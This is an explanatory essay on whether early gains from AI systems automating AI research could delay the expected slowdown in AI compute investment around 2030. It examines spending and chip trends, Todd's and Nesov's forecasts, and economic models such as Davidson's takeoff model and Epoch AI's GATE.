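# Whether early gains from automating AI research will keep investment in AI computing power growing past 2030

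## Why AI computing power has grown so fast and why the growth is expected to slow

Compute is the computing power that AI developers use to train their models, run them and test research ideas. It comes from specialised chips, most of them in large data centres, and the amount has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train a notable AI model has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Google DeepMind commissioned the report. Many analysts expect growth in compute to slow around 2030, as money, chips and electricity run short. But AI systems have begun to do part of the work of AI research, and on one view, if this helps enough for investors to notice, they will invest more and the slowdown will come later.

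### What developers do with compute

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and training sets those numbers by running through huge amounts of data. Developers use computing power in three ways. They first run experiments, training smaller or partial models to learn which methods are worth trying at full scale. They then do the final training run, which takes a few months for a leading model. Finally, they run the model for users, which is called inference and requires more computing power as people ask more questions.

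OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The company's computing power had grown about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments used the other 90%. A laboratory that gained many automated assistants would have more ideas to test, and would probably want more chips to test them on.

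Partial automation of AI research means that AI systems do some of the work, such as writing code and running experiments, and people do the rest. Cunningham and colleagues summarise tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on models released earlier in 2026. On optimisation problems, where the goal is to get the best possible score on some measure, the models generally did better than people who had between 8 and 40 hours. On complex debugging problems, the models had low pass rates.

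Use is growing fast despite such gaps. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that carry out long programming tasks by themselves), valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. Heavy use is weak evidence about the research speedup, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it, on the same compute. Faster research would mainly raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning that developers would need less compute to reach a given level of ability. This does not count as growth in compute, because better algorithms get more out of existing chips without adding new ones.

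### Spending times performance per dollar

Developers buy more compute because, once models begin to make progress on a task, more compute usually brings more progress. Epoch AI found few signs that this pattern was ending. Revenue has followed, roughly tripling each year at the leading companies.

The compute that buyers add in a year equals the money they spend on chips times the performance that each dollar buys, so the growth rates of the two multiply. Estimates from early 2025 for the largest training runs put the growth of spending at 2.5 times a year and that of chip performance per dollar at 1.3 times. A further factor of 1.3 stood for the better fit of newer chips to AI work:

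2.5 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 4.2

Spending supplies nearly two-thirds of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. The factor for better fit is the least certain number, because forecasters extrapolated it from past trends. A recent calculation suggests it can be larger. In November 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The calculation accounts for memory and communication between chips, but it covers only one year and one kind of work.

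The performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), as the number of chips and the performance per chip each rose 1.6-fold a year. Hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, the same as in the calculation above.

Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3 times a year in the total stock of AI chips. The figure comes from data that Epoch AI compiled up to January 2026 and covers the whole period since 2022. It describes the recent past better than the present because it includes the rush of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when quarterly additions of computing capacity were growing roughly sixfold a year. Epoch AI finds that these additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If purchases continue at that rate, growth in the total stock will also slow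 towards 2.5-fold a year, because newer chips soon make up most of the stock.

Training runs have grown faster than the installed capacity of AI chips, which is possible only if each run takes a larger share of that capacity. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, though Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates for models released after 2024 are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that a single leading run used about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025. If that share doubled every year, one run would need every AI chip in the world after a little more than five years.

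The latest chip data also show that the main source of growth shifted in 2025 from higher spending to better performance per dollar. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for chip purchases add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Spending therefore tripled in 2024 but grew only 1.6-fold in 2025. Compute kept growing quickly in 2025 because buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, and each dollar bought 91% more performance than the year before. Such improvements are uneven from year to year, and over the three years performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year.

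The leading developers have not slowed down in the same way. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both rent most of their chips, so they can grow faster than the industry by renting a larger share of what it owns, but this too cannot continue indefinitely.

### What happens when spending stops rising

If yearly spending levels off, the compute that buyers add each year will grow only as fast as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66.

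Growth in the total stock takes a few years to slow after growth in purchases does. If purchases had long been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then stopped growing, the stock would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, assuming that no chips retire. A tenfold increase takes two and a half years at 2.5-fold annual growth, nearly six years at 1.49-fold, and almost nine at the older figure of 1.3. Chips also cannot improve forever. Epoch AI cites theoretical work suggesting they could improve at least another fiftyfold, which would take about ten years at the recent rate.

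Money is the obvious limit, since spending has supplied most of the growth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips) since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. If chip purchases grew 2.5-fold a year, they would rise from $196 billion in 2025 to $19 trillion in 2030, well over half of what the United States economy produces in a year. Even at 1.6-fold a year, they would reach about $2 trillion. At some point investors and companies will reach a spending ceiling, the most they will put into AI compute in a year. That ceiling depends a good deal on what they believe about the future, because AI laboratories pay for most of their spending with outside investment and much less of it with revenue, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

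A shortage of chips can limit the growth of AI computing power even when money is plentiful. In 2025, high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, was scarce, as was advanced packaging, the step that joins the two into one unit. Epoch AI found that the supply of processors themselves was not the bottleneck. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of the leading designs. In early 2025, phone chips still occupied most of its most advanced production lines, so AI chip production could grow by displacing them. Once AI chips fill those lines, further growth will require new factories.

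Power is the third constraint. By January 2026, the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to Epoch AI figures reported by The Decoder. The power needs of leading supercomputers have doubled every year, even though newer chips do more work per watt. On that trend, the largest training run of 2030 would draw about 10 gigawatts, more than all but the largest power plants generate. To get around this, developers can spread a run across several sites, and they can add solar panels with batteries, or gas generators that bypass the grid. But a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

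Shortages also feed back into the money limit. When chips or power are scarce their prices rise, and the same budget buys less compute.

### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI examined these limits and the supply of training data, and concluded that existing trends could continue until 2030. The largest models would then use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> arithmetic operations, in clusters of chips costing about $200 billion. Revenue could keep up if it continued to triple. Epoch AI called investment the key uncertainty. Chip orders and spending plans supported the trend until about 2028, and after that it depended on whether AI kept becoming more useful.

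This is a claim about what is feasible, and it extends past trends unless something clearly stands in the way. So far, growth has matched or exceeded those trends. The report projected that training costs would grow two- to threefold a year, and Epoch AI's dashboard put the growth at 3.5-fold a year in November 2026. The report also projected that the stock of installed chips would grow 2.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI later estimated that it tripled in 2025. One year is a short test, though, and the hardest part of the projection is the end of the decade, when the sums are largest.

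Epoch AI gave three reasons why the trends might break:

- Society might change how it steers AI development, for instance if investors lost confidence or governments regulated tightly.
- Chips or energy might hold up the building of data centres.
- The way people produce AI might itself change, for instance through substantial automation of research and development.

Automation differs from the rest because the report presents it mainly as a way AI progress could outpace the forecast, not as a basis for the forecast. The report describes automation spreading across many kinds of work, including AI research, and treats better algorithms as complementary to more compute. A separate passage raises the possibility that investment could rise above its trend if continued progress made markets more confident of future returns. It cites a simplified economic model in which a large enough training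 run can automate all work and the best level of AI investment quickly exceeds a tenth of world output. The report does not link faster progress from automation to this rise in investment, but the case for a later slowdown does, by treating research automation as the source of investors' greater confidence.

### The date of saturation and its level

The saturation point is the date after which growth in AI compute slows sharply, on current figures from between 2.5- and 3.3-fold a year towards 1.5-fold. A single weak quarter would not be enough to mark it. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth in chip sales had slowed further since 2024, but the evidence was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A common forecast is that saturation will come between 2028 and 2032.

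How much compute the world has at that date is a separate question. In the table, chip spending starts at $200 billion a year, close to the 2025 figure, and grows steadily until it reaches a ceiling, while chips improve 1.49-fold a year. The ceilings are invented for illustration.

| Spending ceiling per year | Yearly growth of spending before the ceiling | Years until saturation | Compute added per year at saturation, compared with the start |
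|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 1.6× | 4.9 | 71× |
| $2 trillion | 2.5× | 2.5 | 27× |
| $4 trillion | 1.6× | 6.4 | 250× |

With the spending ceiling at $2 trillion, faster spending growth brings saturation forward by more than two years. It also lowers the level of compute at which saturation occurs, because chips have had less time to improve. Even so, faster growth provides at least as much compute on every date as slower growth, and a good deal more for the first few years. Doubling the ceiling without changing spending growth delays saturation by a year and a half and more than triples the level at which it occurs. Early gains from automated research could therefore delay saturation if they raised the ceiling on what investors will spend, or hasten it if they only persuaded investors to reach the same ceiling sooner.

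## The argument, premise by premise

Before automated research can raise what investors will spend on compute, several things have to go right in sequence. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI speeds up coding and AI research by a visible amount.
2. The speedup raises the profit that companies and investors expect from more compute.
3. Investors respond with more capital than they would otherwise give.
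4. That capital becomes working compute in time.
5. The saturation point therefore comes later than about 2030.

If any step fails, the conclusion doesn't follow. Saturation might still come late, but for some other reason, such as a surge in military spending or strong sales of AI to hospitals.

### What each step needs

The argument requires that automation speed up AI research and that the people who decide on investment be able to see the speedup. Both are hard to establish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the extent and eventual effects of the automation as uncertain. Most existing data are scores on capability tests, which may not reflect what happens in a working laboratory.

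The expected profit on the next chip a company buys then has to rise, whatever happens to the profit on chips it already owns. Faster research could raise that expected profit if companies have more good ideas than compute to test them. It could also lower it if better algorithms let a company serve the same customers with fewer chips. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models how AI changes the returns to research investment. In the model, the effect depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

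The third premise depends heavily on the words "than they would otherwise give". An investor who assumed in 2024 that AI would soon write most code has no reason to invest more when it does, so only gains beyond what investors already expected can bring in extra money. Tom Davidson's economic model of AI progress assumes a "wake-up" after which investment grows faster. Investors may also respond slowly. In a discussion under *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a 2026 forum post, one participant pointed out that AI data centres existed before ChatGPT, yet construction reached a trillion dollars a year only some years after the business became visibly profitable. Another objected that investors would surely notice a widely predicted trend once it began to come true.

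Capital then has to be turned into working chips, which already takes about two years for the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about another year. If investors first see convincing gains in 2029, the chips they pay for would start running in 2031 or later. More money may not relieve some shortages at all on this timescale. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* attributes the coming slowdown to a limited supply of skilled workers and of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on chips.

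The extra money also has to be large to delay saturation. Even if chips keep improving at their recent rate, spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year to keep purchases of compute on their present trend. Investors would therefore have to accept a spending ceiling about 1.7 times as high to postpone saturation by one year, and nearly five times as high to postpone it by three.

### Benjamin Todd's two races

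The argument grows out of an introduction to AI forecasting that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published in 2025. Todd held that progress in AI depends on growth in compute and in the research workforce, and that neither could keep up its pace much beyond 2030. He estimated that total compute was tripling each year and expected this to slow between 2028 and 2032, for reasons that he put into rough figures:

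| Constraint | Within reach by about 2028 | After a further tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Tens of billions of dollars for a leading cluster | Hundreds of billions, more than the big technology companies' yearly profits |
| Electricity for AI chips | 4% or more of the United States supply | 40% or more |
| Chip production at TSMC | Five times the 2025 output of AI chips, which Todd thought comfortable | Fifty times, which he called a huge challenge |

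Another tenfold increase would bring the cost of a cluster to trillions of dollars. Todd thought that possible only if AI had become a top military priority or was already earning trillions.

The other constraint was the supply of researchers. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress in algorithms takes an ever larger workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. If the number of researchers has to double every one to three years, companies eventually run out of people to hire. Todd expected workforce growth to start slowing in the early 2030s.

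Todd described the years to 2032 as two races. AI has to earn enough revenue to pay for the next training run before that run becomes unaffordable, and it has to start contributing to research before the supply of human researchers runs out. If AI overcomes these bottlenecks, progress continues or accelerates. Otherwise, it slows. He put the odds at about even, though he said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

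To illustrate the slow outcome, he used the advance that separated GPT-4 from GPT-3 as a yardstick. With compute and algorithmic efficiency growing threefold a year, another leap of that size takes about two and a half years. If they grew by only 50% a year, he calculated, it would take more than 14. That is about right if the 50% is their combined growth. If each grows by 50%, the leap would take about seven years, half his estimate.

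Todd treated revenue and research separately, but in the five-step argument, success in research brings in the money. He came closest to making this connection when he wrote about coding, which he thought could quickly produce hundreds of billions of dollars of value, enough to pay for continued growth in compute.

### The sceptical scenario and what 2026 has overtaken

Todd also set out the best case he could find against rapid progress. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best where a computer can check them quickly. Models might therefore become superhuman at short, well-defined tasks but stay poor at the long, vague, context-dependent tasks that make up most professional work. A programmer who spends half the working day deciding what to build and talking to colleagues would get only about 1.8 times as much done by coding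 ten times faster.

AI would then remain a tool that makes researchers more productive, but not enough to start a feedback loop. Revenue would never justify training runs that cost more than $10 billion, and progress would slow sharply after about 2028. Profit margins on the leading models would then collapse, making the next training run even harder to pay for.

The $10 billion covers only the use of the chips during the run, and on Todd's figures the cluster costs about ten times as much. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the growth of AI compute, found a similar barrier in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) by extrapolating the cost of whole training systems. He projected that a leading system would cost $22–28 billion in 2026, about $140 billion in 2028 and about $770 billion in 2030. He considered the 2028 cost borderline plausible but doubted that anyone would pay the 2030 cost unless AI had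 by then become "a transformative commercial success". He calculated that once funding stops rising, it would take another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold increase in a training system's compute from 2022 to 2028.

Revenue growth has weakened parts of the sceptical scenario, and the lack of a business model no longer looks likely to stop training runs at $10 billion. Todd wrote that revenue at leading AI companies was more than tripling each year. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew tenfold a year for several years. The group expects a slowdown and puts the current rate at five- to sevenfold. Todd's rough figure for Anthropic's 2024 revenue was $1 billion, which would reach $10 billion a year later at tenfold growth. However, revenue is not profit, and the largest training runs keep getting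 more expensive.

Todd also wrote that AI could do only software tasks that take a person less than an hour. Tests summarised by Cunningham and colleagues show that the models of 2026 are well past that on optimisation problems. The models are still weak at complex debugging, which gives Todd's sceptic some support because debugging is closer to the messy work he had in mind.

Todd's estimate of compute growth has held up. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. Todd attributed the growth to spending doubling each year and efficiency improving 1.6-fold, but by 2025 those rates had nearly reversed, with efficiency growing faster than spending. Total growth was nearly the same, but the investment argument is about spending, which grew more slowly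 than he assumed.

He may also have worried too little about chip supply, since demand exceeded it in November 2026. He and Nesov both placed the jump to hundreds of billions of dollars per cluster after 2028, and nothing that happened in 2026 removes that jump.

### A more modest version

A comment on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss AI safety, contains a much weaker form of the argument. It replies to a post on how much fully automating AI research would speed up progress. The commenter is almost certainly Nesov, because the same distinctive reasoning appears in his running notes, *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*.

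Nesov starts from the premise that language models reason far faster than people do but learn difficult new skills only when somebody trains the next version, which takes weeks or months even if AI systems do all the work. AI could therefore take over all AI research and still make original discoveries at roughly a human pace. Any speedup laboratories get today would mostly disappear once compute stopped growing quickly, because researchers would soon use up the easy discoveries that bigger experiments had made possible.

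On this view, automation's only effect on the slowdown in compute growth would be to delay it slightly. AI that could train its own successors would be useful for many more kinds of work, so companies could sell to a larger market.

This supports the argument less than it might seem to. Nesov assumes full automation, which is more than the argument requires, and still expects only a slight extension. That extension also comes mainly from what AI companies can sell rather than from faster research. He doesn't quantify "slight". In his notes he allows that funding could climb "into slightly more absurd territory" if better models keep enlarging the market, but not far unless something makes modern industry obsolete.

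His reasoning depends on nobody finding a way for models to learn quickly, and he gives about even odds that AI will learn faster than human researchers by 2032 or 2033. Another participant doubted his starting assumption, arguing that AI that could do nearly everything within current methods would probably be good enough to find better methods too.

### Three routes from automation to investment

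Automation can bring in capital by three routes, and each calls for different evidence.

A laboratory can sell coding tools to outside programmers and use the revenue to pay for compute or to persuade investors to pay for it. Todd had this route in mind when he wrote about the value of coding. It requires only that customers find the tools worth the price, so it can work even if the laboratory's own research goes no faster.

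AI can also make research inside the laboratory cheaper by doing work that employees used to do. Each dollar of the research budget then goes further, and managers may decide that a larger budget is worthwhile. Chan and colleagues propose tracking capital's share of research spending, which should rise as money moves from salaries to compute. The measure is useful but ambiguous, because the share also rises when a company buys more chips for researchers who have no AI help. The direct savings cannot exceed the salaries that a company no longer pays, so this route can add a lot to compute investment only if cheaper research makes managers want much more research and more experiments.

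Investors may also put money in now because they expect full automation later. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, and that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is coming. An investor who agrees might buy a stake now, even if current tools earn little and have barely sped up research. Such expectations can raise investment before revenue does, but they can also reverse suddenly.

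### Two invented laboratories

Two extreme cases show the difference between these routes. A laboratory could double the speed of its research but keep this secret and sell nothing. A coding company could sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of programming tools a year without speeding up its own research at all.

The secretive laboratory has a real research speedup but attracts almost no capital with it, because it has no customers and outside investors have heard nothing that would raise their expectations. Its managers know about the speedup and may want more compute, but they can spend only the money they already have. If the laboratory belongs to a very rich company, that could be a large sum, and cheaper research would then raise investment without outsiders noticing. Otherwise, the speedup can influence investors only once it produces better models, and even then they cannot easily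 tell whether the improvement came from automation, extra chips or one good idea.

Investors see the coding company's sales and pay for more chips, suppliers build them, and saturation may well come later. Yet the company's research has not sped up. This can happen if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, so that faster coding helps customers but not the research. The company's success increases investment, but it doesn't support the claim that faster research does so, because a translation service with the same sales would have had the same effect.

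When spending on chips rises after a good year for coding tools, the rise is evidence about the market for software. Linking it to AI research requires a separate measure of research speed. The AI Futures Project measures the two separately. Its forecast of when AI will be able to replace a company's human programmers uses both the coding speedup inside laboratories and company revenue. The group notes that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for serving users, so revenue can rise when capabilities have not.

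It is harder to tell whether investors are responding to sales or to research speed with real companies than with the invented ones. Real companies sell much the same models that their own researchers use, so sales and research speed will tend to rise together.

### The claim that AI can accelerate itself

The five-step argument relies on the investment loop, in which better AI brings in money that buys more compute. Much of the writing on automated research is instead about the research loop, in which better AI finds better methods, which improve AI again. This loop could speed up AI progress with no new hardware. Todd observes in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that it has received the most attention.

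Whether the research loop sustains itself depends on how much further progress each improvement leads to. Suppose a 1% improvement in methods helps AI find another 0.5%, which helps it find another 0.25%, and so on. The total gain levels off at about 2%. If a 1% improvement instead led to more than another 1%, and that pattern continued, each round would be larger than the last. Forethought, a research organisation, calls this runaway progress a software intelligence explosion.

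The investment argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. A feedback loop that fades out could still leave AI research twice as fast as before, which might be enough to impress investors. An explosion also wouldn't prove the argument right, because AI could improve rapidly on existing chips while growth in compute slowed in 2030 as forecasters expect, though the slowdown would matter less.

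Estimates of the research speedup can therefore mislead if people apply them to investment. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much faster AI software would improve after automation if automation doesn't cause an intelligence explosion, and it assumes that compute grows at a constant rate. That assumption partly builds in a later saturation point for investment, so the result is not evidence that investment will saturate later.

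Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two further loops that do involve hardware. In one, AI improves chip technology. In the other, AI increases the number of chips, and the central example is robots that mine the raw materials, build the chip factories and run them. The investment loop requires much less. It relies on ordinary purchases from factories that people run, so it cannot outpace those factories.

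## How economic models link automation to investment

Economists and forecasters have built several models in which automation leads to more investment in AI. The models differ mainly in what drives that investment. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, investment speeds up once AI reaches a set level of ability. In Epoch AI's GATE, a hypothetical planner who knows what AI will be worth decides how much to invest. Two papers from 2026 tie investment to output, so more money is available for compute when AI makes a company or the whole economy richer. None of these models includes an investor who sees a laboratory's research speeding up and decides to pay for more chips, which the five-step argument requires.

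### Davidson's takeoff model and its wake-up

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out Davidson's simulation, which he built to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. Its three core production formulas cover goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and AI computing power. These inputs can only partly replace one another, so the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest.

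The wake-up is the moment when governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies grasp how much AI could be worth. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson places it at the point where AI can do about 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn from doing them. He equates this with about $3 trillion a year of extra output. AI doesn't have to be producing that much yet, because a task counts as soon as it would be profitable to hand over to AI and organisations could rearrange their work to do so within a year. Davidson expected impressive demonstrations to convince people well before the money came in.

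Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates how fast spending grows before and after the wake-up. The table converts his continuous growth rates into yearly multiples.

| Spending on | Yearly growth before the wake-up | Yearly growth after it |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training run | About 2.1× until 2030 | 2.6× at first, later 1.25× |
| Hardware research | 1.05× | 1.19× |
| Software research | 1.22× | 1.28× |

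The figure of 2.1 follows from his forecast that the largest training run of 2030 would cost about 400 times as much as the largest of 2022. If the wake-up has not happened by 2030, he assumes the largest run then grows only as fast as the world's total computing power. His model therefore has its own slowdown around 2030, which lasts until the wake-up.

Most of the burst after the wake-up comes from developers giving the largest run a bigger share of the world's existing chips. Davidson thought this share could rise tenfold to a thousandfold before hitting a practical limit. The number of chips grows much more slowly, by about 25% a year. He based that growth estimate on rough comparisons, such as the growth of munitions output in the Second World War (mostly 20% to 45% a year, continuously compounded) and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. He called his numbers "wild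 guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

After the wake-up, then, the speed of chip production limits compute, and willingness to pay hardly matters. Davidson does cap spending at 10% of world output, or roughly $10 trillion a year. He started from the roughly 60% of output that goes to wages and cut it heavily to allow for the other costs of running AI and the chance that AI work would earn less than human work. In his simulations, AI can usually do all cognitive work before spending reaches the cap.

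More money for hardware research also takes a long time to improve chips. Historically, each doubling of cumulative hardware research has led to roughly five doublings in chip performance per dollar. But even a sharp rise in one year's research budget adds little to a total built up over decades. Davidson calculated that chips would take more than ten years to reach their new, faster rate of improvement. He worried that this estimate was too cautious, because he had allowed research budgets to grow faster but not to jump.

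Davidson expected the number of chips to grow 25% a year after the wake-up. Spending on AI chips has since grown much faster than that, even in 2025, when growth slowed to 1.6-fold, partly because AI chips have been displacing other products. Davidson had noticed this displacement but left it out of his estimate because it doesn't increase the total number of chips. His 25% figure will matter more once AI chips have few other products left to displace.

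It is hard to say whether the wake-up has already happened, because nobody measures the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily do. Investors put in the money before AI was adding anywhere near $3 trillion a year to the economy, and Cunningham and colleagues describe AI's measured contribution to output as still small. Investors seem to have acted on expectations, which fits Davidson's remark about demonstrations better than it fits a fixed threshold.

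The biggest gap in the model is that it leaves out firms' incentives to invest, which Davidson called a significant weakness in a discussion of his report. He simply assumes that investment rises after the wake-up. He added that AI companies might fail to capture the value they create, and might then be unable to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after many people had woken up. When a reader asked about falling prices, which bear on the same problem, Davidson replied that his model covers some of their effect. He gave the example that if AI supplied a hundred times as much therapy, the price would drop and the value of the industry would rise by much less than a hundredfold.

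Faster AI research affects investment in this model only by helping AI reach the 6% threshold sooner. Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the wider economy. He thought that by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. But a system that doubled the pace of AI research and could do nothing else would not trigger a wake-up until its discoveries had produced AI with wider uses.

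### GATE and its planner

Davidson conceded that his model lacked a profit motive and mentioned that Epoch AI was working on a model in which investment decisions follow from future returns. Epoch AI published *GATE*, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in 2025, two years after his report. In GATE, investment buys chips, chip factories, data centres and research. These make more computing power available, which automates tasks and so raises output. Part of the extra output goes back into AI.

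In Epoch AI's model, a "social planner" decides how much to invest. Economists use this term for an imaginary person who runs the whole economy and tries to make households' total consumption as large as possible, counting consumption in later years for somewhat less. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, AI and other capital. Epoch AI used a planner to avoid making arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete.

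By this estimate, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion. That is more than 100 times the $196 billion spent on AI chips that year, although the $25 trillion also covers factories, buildings and research.

A hypothetical example shows how the sum gets so large. Suppose full automation would add $50 trillion a year to world output. Achieving it one year sooner would then be worth about $50 trillion, so a planner who could do that for $25 trillion would come out about $25 trillion ahead. A company that expected to keep a twentieth of the gain would pay at most $2.5 trillion for the same speedup, and real investors have further reasons to invest less.

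Adjustment costs, which represent the practical difficulty of expanding quickly, keep the planner from investing even more at once. Doubling the stock of chips in one year costs more than doubling it over five, so the planner spreads the building out. Epoch AI also included limits on energy and on how efficient chips can become.

In the standard version of the GATE model, the planner knows from the start how much computing power each stage of automation will take, so a good year for AI coding tools doesn't change its plans. Early gains can still make the economy richer, but they can't raise investment by changing expectations.

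An optional version of GATE drops this perfect foresight. The planner is unsure how much computing power automation requires and revises that belief as results come in. Epoch AI expected this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. This version is the closest these models come to the premise that early gains draw in more capital, since the planner would spend more after better results than expected and less after disappointing ones. However, the planner learns from how much work AI can take over with a given amount of compute, not from the speed of research inside a laboratory.

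A second option makes the planner undervalue research, to reflect that some of its benefits go to people who didn't pay for it. The user chooses the size of the undervaluation, so GATE can show what happens when investors capture only part of the gain but can't estimate how large that part is.

Epoch AI lists several omissions in GATE that bear on investment. The model treats computing power and algorithms as the only inputs to better AI and ignores the supply of data, so it could overstate how much extra chips improve AI. Its list of tasks is fixed, so no new kinds of work appear as old ones disappear. It has no competing firms, and therefore no price wars or profit margins. As a forecast for 2025, the $25 trillion would have been too high by a factor of more than a hundred, and a model that far from actual spending can't be used to predict when investment will reach the saturation point.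 It does show that, if automation works roughly as Epoch AI assumes, limits on AI's value to society need not be what stops investment.

### Output that pays for research

*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Davidson and three economists, including Halperin, models economies in which progress in one field of research speeds up progress in others, and in which output funds research. If AI raises output, there is more to spend on chips and experiments, which improve AI further.

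If the cost of a frontier model keeps rising tenfold every two years, a single model will cost more than $1 trillion in 2030, which they think is unlikely unless AI itself raises output. The figure implies a cost of about $1 billion in 2024, followed by three tenfold increases. That rate is about 3.2-fold a year, slightly below the recent growth in training costs.

A trillion dollars, the cost of one model from one company, is around 1% of world output. Investors can pay in advance for growth they expect, and so far they have. But if the cost kept growing tenfold every two years, it would reach 10% of world output by 2032. By then, either the economy would have to be growing much faster or the trend would have to end.

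Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also worked out a general test for whether several feedback loops together can keep speeding up. The test takes everything that builds up over time, such as better algorithms and stocks of chips, and records in a matrix how strongly each one affects the growth of every other. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue measures the strength of the whole system, and growth accelerates by itself if that value is above 1.

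In a hypothetical economy with only algorithms and chips, suppose a 1% increase in either one raises the yearly additions to both by 0.5%. If each affected only itself, each feedback loop would have a strength of 0.5 and would fade. Because each also helps the other, the combined strength is exactly 1, the borderline between fading and accelerating. A study of the research loop alone can therefore miss an acceleration that investment in chips makes possible.

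Some forecasts do not model investment. The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, takes future growth in compute as an input and calculates how much automated coding and research would speed up software progress. If a user assumes that growth in compute slows around 2030, it slows then regardless of how much automation speeds up research. The model can therefore be used to estimate how much a slowdown in compute would hold back AI progress, but not whether early gains from automation would postpone the slowdown. If they would, the model's forecasts of later AI progress are a little too slow.

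### A condition with three parts

Cunningham and colleagues apply the general test to AI research and arrive at a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if nothing from outside, such as the number of human researchers, grows any more. With a single letter for each elasticity, it reads:

bc / (1 − a) + y(t + d) + yc(e + k) / (1 − a) > 1

An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another.

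| Letter | A 1% increase in this | changes this by the stated percentage |
|---|---|---|
| a | Algorithmic efficiency | The rate of new algorithmic improvements, directly |
| b | AI capability | The rate of new algorithmic improvements |
| c | Algorithmic efficiency | AI capability |
| y | AI capability | Output |
| t | Training compute | AI capability |
| d | Data | AI capability |
| e | Compute for experiments | The rate of new algorithmic improvements |
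| k | Compute for running AI researchers | The rate of new algorithmic improvements |

The expression bc / (1 − a) measures the strength of the research loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable (c), and more capable AI finds further improvements faster (b). Dividing by 1 − a accounts for how each discovery affects the search for the next one. If discoveries keep getting harder to make, a is small or negative, so the divisor is large and the loop is weak.

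The rest of the condition describes the investment loop, which takes two paths. In y(t + d), more capable AI raises output, and the extra output funds training compute and data that make AI more capable again. This can happen even if algorithms never improve. In yc(e + k) / (1 − a), the extra output funds compute for experiments and for AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms and so to more capable AI. Both expressions contain y, so if AI has no effect on output, y is zero and only the research loop remains.

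Cunningham and colleagues let output stand for either the output of a whole economy or the revenue of one AI company, and they also consider reading it as the budget a company can raise. In every case they assume that 1% more output leads to 1% more new chips and data, with no spending ceiling and no wait for a data centre. The condition describes an investment loop that works perfectly, which favours the argument for a later slowdown.

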